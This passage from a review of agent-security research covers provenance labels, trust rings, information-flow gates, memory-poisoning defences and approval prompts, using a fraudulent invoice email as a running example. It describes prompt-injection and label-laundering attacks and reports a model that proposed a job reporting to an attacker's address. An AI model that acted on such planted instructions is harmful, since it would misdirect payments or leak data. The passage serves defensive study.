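Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate ring 3 text as strongly as an attack, and they suggest using more rings. But somebody would still have to decide which outside text belongs in a more trusted ring. If that choice depended on a passage's content, the system would again be judging content, which the design was meant to avoid. The scores for ordinary requests don't measure the suppression of legitimate text, since those requests were open-ended and didn't ask about untrusted documents.

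Ring numbers can be laundered as easily as any other label. If software returns an agent's summary of the printer's email as the agent's own words, the account number moves from ring 3 to ring 1 and is no longer penalized. An email that the clerk pastes into the chat would arrive in ring 2. The paper assumes that the application assigns every ring correctly and that an attacker can't influence the assignment.

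Adding these parts also requires access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model from a vendor can't make the change itself.

### Do more capable models heed labels better?

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 on conflicts between old and current information. In one case, a calendar entry in the prompt puts a meeting in Room B, while an old note puts it in Room A. The model chose from three options, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows how often each size chose correctly when the two items had no labels, when each was labelled with its source and date, and when the old item was removed.

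| Parameters | No marks | Source and date shown | Old item removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Showing the source and date helped every model, by over 50 percentage points for the two larger ones and about 30 for the two smaller ones. Labelling the current item as authoritative cut reliance on the old one by 42 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 33 in the 8-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference to the smaller two. A general written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

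Larger models were also easier to mislead with a date. When the outdated note carried a newer date than the correct entry, reliance on the note rose by 56 points in the largest model and 26 in the smallest. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly, so they seem to have given them too much weight. An attacker may not need to forge a date, because a fraudulent email about the printer's bank is newer than last year's entry in the supplier register. A model that has learned to prefer recent information could choose the email for that reason.

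Hu and Ramachandran tested stale facts rather than attacks, and their largest model is small by current standards. The four models also differ in training data and tuning, so Hu and Ramachandran don't claim to have isolated the effect of capability.

*LaunderBench* (2026) tested a related skill on twelve models from four families. Each model had to identify the sources in a chain, for example by separating a witness's own account from somebody else's report of it. Four models made no mistakes, while others treated relayed reports as first-hand testimony. Small open models labelled nearly everything as hearsay, which is cautious but makes the labels useless. The paper calls the skill "capability-gated" and warns that a cheap, obedient model may not be qualified to judge provenance. But working out a source is harder than reading a label that already names it, so these results are better evidence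 about which models should assign labels than about which will heed them.

Model size is a poor guide across model families. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured how much a system prompt changes a model's internal computation. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score levelled off at 19–20% between 14 and 72 billion parameters. In the Llama family, it rose from 36% at 3 billion to 64% at 70 billion. Gemma 2 scored about 46% at 2 billion parameters, up from 33% for the previous generation at the same size. These scores are for system prompts, not source labels, and a large internal change doesn't guarantee obedience, but they suggest that a developer's design and training choices can matter more than the number of parameters.

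The results for the vendor-run models in Motwani's test support the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 5.5 ranks below Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's range, but both heeded the labels far more reliably than GPT-6.1 Terra did. Ability probably helps a model understand a label, but training probably has more influence on whether it then declines to act. To test this, researchers could fine-tune some copies of one pretrained model to rank their sources and others on ordinary tasks alone, then show all of them the same labelled email.

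## What does enforcement outside the model add, and what does it cost?

Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* documented in 2025. A model that follows labels today may therefore stop following them when an attacker finds the right wording. Enforcement outside the model leaves the decision to allow an action to ordinary code, which checks the labels on the text that led to the action and can block it regardless of the model's output.

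Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, argue that a label protects an agent only if code outside the model acts on it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer, puts a warning and markers around outside text. They tested a reasoning model with the same warning and markers around a stored note about an attacker's email. The owner then asked for the daily health check that the email had suggested, and in 19 of 20 trials the model proposed a scheduled job that would report to the attacker's web address.

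But the owner had asked for the job in the email, so the model was partly following instructions. Labels did much better with most models in Motwani's back office, although nobody had adapted those attacks to the labels. A company whose assistant only drafts payments might reasonably accept a model that nearly always follows a label, but if the assistant can send money by itself, ignoring a label even once could be expensive.

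### One payment request at the gate

The clerk asks the assistant to pay the printer's November invoice. Software labels the request trusted, because it came from the clerk's session, and labels the printer's email untrusted. The model reads both and writes a tool call to the payment function with an amount and account number 4471. Before running the call, the software checks the relevant labels against a policy for that function.

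*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* states the check precisely. A call to a tool *f* with details *a*₁ to *a*ₙ may run only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every detail *a*ᵢ

where ℓ is the label of everything in the model's context when it chose the call, ℓᵢ is the label of one detail, and each π is the least trusted label that the policy accepts. The symbol ⊑ here means "is at least as trusted as". The table applies the check to four versions of the payment.

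| Source of the account number | Has the model read the email? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | No | The payment goes ahead |
| Email | Yes | The software blocks the payment or asks the clerk |
| Supplier register | Yes | A strict gate blocks it, because the email may have influenced the decision to pay |
| Email, and the clerk has approved this exact payment | Yes | The payment goes ahead |

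The third result is inconvenient because an assistant has to read invoices to pay them. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a finer gate that checks each protected detail separately and also checks whether the call should happen at all. Without the second check, an email with only correct details could still cause the assistant to pay the same invoice twice. The gate requires a single-use permission for the call, and the software cancels that permission before the action runs. The gate also checks the effect of any content that another program will execute, such as a database command.

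In 400 test episodes with coding agents, nothing unauthorised got past this gate, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The other episodes can include failures unrelated to the gate, such as malformed output, so their number doesn't measure how much the gate reduced task completion.

Maloyan and Namiot's rule for an action *a* is roughly

allow(*a*) ⇔ known(*a*) ∧ complete(*a*) ∧ (sources(*a*) ⊆ *T* ∨ approved(*a*))

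The software allows an action only if it recognises that kind of action and can account for everything that influenced it. In addition, either every source must belong to the trusted set *T*, or the owner must have approved that exact action. The sources include everything the model has read in the session, and the text of the tool call inherits their labels, so the model can't remove the label from an attacker's account number by retyping it. An approval expires, works only once, and arrives through a separate device that the model can't write to.

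They prove that no other action can get through, given seven assumptions, including that every read and write passes through the checks, that the model can't edit the labels, and that nobody can forge an approval. Their working code covers five of the ten points where an agent needs checks, and they haven't yet measured how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

### Planning without reading the email

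CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids much of the over-blocking by keeping outside text away from the planning model. Software stores the email in a named variable, and the planning model sees only the name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts details such as the amount due.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the plan in CaMeL can't depend on anything the tools return. A hostile email therefore can't add a step, such as forwarding invoices to a stranger. It can still supply a false account number, so CaMeL also checks where each value came from before a tool runs. This protection assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are correct.

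CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some of Python's features make it hard to analyse in advance where data can go, which weakens the guarantee. A plan that doesn't change with results also works badly for some tasks. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on tasks that change as the agent works, in which the CaMeL configurations scored zero for usefulness.

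*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model can open a variable and read the contents, but the model's context then becomes untrusted and the gate restricts what it can do next. The agent needs this option for a request such as "do today's tasks on my to-do list", which it can't plan without reading the list. A quarantined model can also read the text and reply in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which tightly limits what an attacker can make it say. The fixed format helps less with an account number, since the attacker's number has the same format as the printer's.

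With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test suite. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against it and every other planner tested, so hiding text wasn't enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers control only the data tools fetch, and they acknowledge that a model can make a harmful mistake even when all its data is trusted.

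Microsoft includes FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In the documentation's main example, an agent handles bug reports, and one report contains an order to read a file of secrets and post it publicly. The agent may read the file, but the contents carry a "private" label, so the software blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment even if the model follows the order.

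By default, the system treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. This is cautious about attacks but permissive about secrecy, because unlabelled payroll data would pass the secrecy check. Before turning on blocking, developers can run the system and see in a log what it would have stopped.

### Memories that cannot start a payment

By the time the clerk asks for a payment, the email may exist only as a note in the agent's memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes software that decides what each memory may do when it is saved. Louck calls this permission to act "authority". Memories from the user or an approved tool may drive an action, and the agent's own notes may inform an answer. Outside text may do neither, although the agent may quote it with its source. A note based on outside text has the same limits.

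A trusted tool can also make an untrusted claim look trustworthy by repeating it, so Louck treats the tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs were. The assistant should therefore ask the supplier register for the printer's account number rather than ask whether 4471 is correct, because including the email's number in the question would make the reply untrusted too.

The system can use an outside value only if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's register and a bank's confirmation service, confirm it, or if the user approves one exact action. Several planted documents that agree don't count, because none of them is trusted.

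Louck used a program that tries every possible sequence of events to check that outside memories can't cause an action in any other way. The program found no violation in 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. It also confirmed that no single step can break the rule from any state that satisfies it. The argument for extending this to any number of memories and sessions was done partly by hand. All of this assumes that the software identifies each source correctly.

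In tests on eight models with no defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered attacks succeeded. A defence that scored each memory by its content stopped the direct attacks but none of the laundered ones. Another, which traced each memory's ancestry, let through 47% of the laundered attacks. Louck's own defence stopped all attacks of both kinds. However, Louck also wrote the competing defences, and the ancestry version treated memories of unclear origin as trusted, so the margin between Louck's defence and the others depends partly on how Louck built them.

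Tests with corrupted sources are more informative, because they break the assumption behind the proof. No attacks succeeded with one corrupted source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the figure back to zero. Attacks also failed when the two corrupted sources shared an owner or an upstream database, because the software counted them as one.

All legitimate actions confirmed by two sources went ahead, and those with fewer confirmations needed the user's approval. Louck hasn't measured how often two such sources exist in practice. If a supplier had just changed banks, the company's register would be out of date, so the clerk would have to decide whether to approve the action.

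### A proved monitor and a measured prompt

Shkolnikov also proves a limit on actions, but puts a second layer around the model to improve its answers. The system ranks its inputs in four levels: the operator's instruction, the user's request, retrieved documents and web results. A monitor written in ordinary code applies five rules, which Shkolnikov calls invariants:

1. The channel sets an input's trust level, and the lowest-trust rule applies to anything derived from several inputs.
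2. Only a token from outside the text can raise a level, which is a form of endorsement.
3. An action runs only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed trust threshold.
4. Every value that the system writes carries its own label, so an intermediate step can't remove it.
5. The task comes from the most trusted channel present.

Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of labelled inputs and found none in which a less trusted input changed the task or caused an action. Because taking the lowest trust level can never raise trust, the result extends to chains of any length. The proof assumes that the monitor, the labelling and the program that carries out actions are sound, but it assumes nothing about the model.

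An operator can define other levels, such as separate ones for text the user types and text the user pastes, so that a typed request can authorise an action but a pasted email can't. The application then has to know which text the user pasted.

The second layer consists of prompts, and Shkolnikov could only measure how well it works. The model first rewrites each less trusted input as plain statements, leaving out any commands. The software then puts each result in a labelled block with random markers and tells the model how to rank the blocks. The table shows results for an unmodified Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters.

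| Measure | One plain prompt | With the prompt layer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions resisted | 27% | 94% |
| Planted false facts kept out | 67% | 82% |
| More trusted source followed in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Web facts attributed to their source | 0% | 92% |
| Quality on ordinary tasks | 77% | 73% |

The samples were small, with 25 cases for attribution and 30 for ordinary quality. The difference for false facts, the one most relevant to the printer's email, could be chance. The first version also couldn't have attributed anything, because its prompt didn't mark where each text came from.

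When Shkolnikov had another model adapt its attacks to the defence, the prompt layer still resisted 87% of them, and no attack caused an action. The test used 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker, so the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. In one failure, the model answered a request for a summary with a haiku. That is harmless, but the same weakness could put a false account number in an answer, and the monitor wouldn't stop it because it only blocks actions.

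A smaller test measured the two parts of the prompt layer separately. With three input channels, labelled blocks alone cut the share of planted instructions the model obeyed from 67% to 25%, while rewriting alone cut it to zero. Each figure comes from only 12 cases.

### What an approval covers

Jiang and colleagues' memory system, PerMIT, hides untrusted memories from the agent's main model. Before the agent can use one, a gate shows the exact value, the user's original request and the source. Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked them in the proof language Lean.

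The first is that every detail reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. The second compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, that start alike and have the same user input, timing and random choices, but may contain completely different untrusted text:

DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂)

DT is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is everything the agent did. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, so hidden text can influence the agent only through those displays and decisions. The theorems assume that the labels are correct, the stored text is unaltered and the display is accurate. Anything the user approves also counts as trusted, even if it is false.

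An approval in PerMIT covers one value and one tool, and the agent can reuse it. A clerk who approves account 4471 for paying the printer won't have to approve it again every month. But the gate also lets the agent use 4471 to pay a different supplier later, because the approval isn't tied to a task or to the other details of the payment. Louck ties each approval to a single action, as do Maloyan and Namiot, which prevents this mistake but requires more approvals.

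A model can also do the approving. On a benchmark of memory attacks called Trojan Hippo, PerMIT's usefulness scores ranged from 86 to 96 out of 100 across four models when every approval was correct. They fell to 79–90 when the agent's own model decided, and to 50–80 with two small models. No attack succeeded in any of these conditions, but at most 10% succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so the benchmark hardly tested whether the approver could stop attacks. Nobody has yet tailored attacks to these checkers, and a checker that reads an attacker's text can be manipulated by it, like any other model.

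PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that once enough users have accepted an item, it needs no further checking. In a simulated community of 120 users, pooling saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. The protection weakens when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Lost tasks and interruptions

Strict enforcement has cut the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that this comparison is unfair, because it lets the unprotected agent act without asking anyone. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most consequential actions. The paper therefore counts approvals as well:

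TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

The table shows results with OpenAI's o3-mini model. Prudentia, the paper's own agent, runs on FIDES and takes the labels and policies into account when it plans.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and a gate | 35.5% | 32.4 |
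| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

A company that already approves every consequential action would therefore save work by adding enforcement. For a company that lets its agent act freely, enforcement would mean fewer completed tasks or more interruptions, but without it, the company's only protection is the model's own caution.

Prudentia avoids opening untrusted text unless the task requires it. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action, so an email that lists ten tasks needs one question instead of ten. But endorsing the whole email also endorses any hidden instruction in it. The clerk would be safer approving only the account number, as in PerMIT.

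How much enforcement reduces task completion depends heavily on the type of task. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line system for agents that asks for approval when data would flow somewhere unsafe. When the researchers denied every request, completion fell from 88.2% to 58.8% on knowledge tasks, but only from 67.8% to 61.8% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

### Somebody has to read the question

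These measurements generally assume a perfect user. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies enforcement to agents that browse the web, explicitly assumes someone who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. Real users who are often asked for approval tend to give it without reading the request, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. In Motwani's enforced condition, every attack that succeeded did so because the simulated user approved a false value.

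Asking users for approval less often should help them catch attacks. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which hostile text reached the model, the first approval request *Flowsh* made was for the attack itself. A user who has had no earlier requests is more likely to look at that one, although the experiment didn't test people's attention.

The prompt also has to contain something the clerk can check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. "Pay $2,300 to account 4471?" looks the same whether the account number is right or wrong. A better prompt would show the account number in the supplier register next to the one in the email, along with the email's date and the phone number the company already has for the printer. Microsoft's prompts currently show the blocked tool and the label that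 caused the block, and Microsoft acknowledges that the prompts need more detail.

Attackers can try to exploit the prompt shown to the user. Maloyan and Namiot expect people to miss errors in long lists of details, even when the display is accurate. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* suggests building these prompts from the system's own labels, which an attacker can't rewrite.

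### False answers and wrong labels

A gate on actions doesn't stop a model from giving false answers. Louck found that planted memories still biased answers under every defence tested, including Louck's own. Santos-Grueiro notes that a change to a program can be fully authorised and still be wrong.

In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) extend enforcement to answers that are a choice or a score, such as whether to escalate a customer's complaint. Their Provenance Gate queries the model again without the comments from outsiders and returns that second decision, which provably can't depend on those comments. In tests, the gate blocked every attack with at most one extra query.

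The gate still accepts new facts from authorised sources but, like other defences that discount weak sources, it also excludes an outsider's true correction.

Wrong labels are a problem for every system in this section. Suppose a colleague copies the number from the fraudulent email into the supplier register. The register counts as trusted, so the gate would let the payment through. Louck's two-source rule wouldn't help, because it applies only to values from untrusted memories. The company would need a separate control on who can change the register, and perhaps a phone call to the supplier before any change takes effect.

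A gate also can't stop an action that bypasses it, such as a plug-in writing directly to disk. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox, an environment that limits what a plug-in can do.
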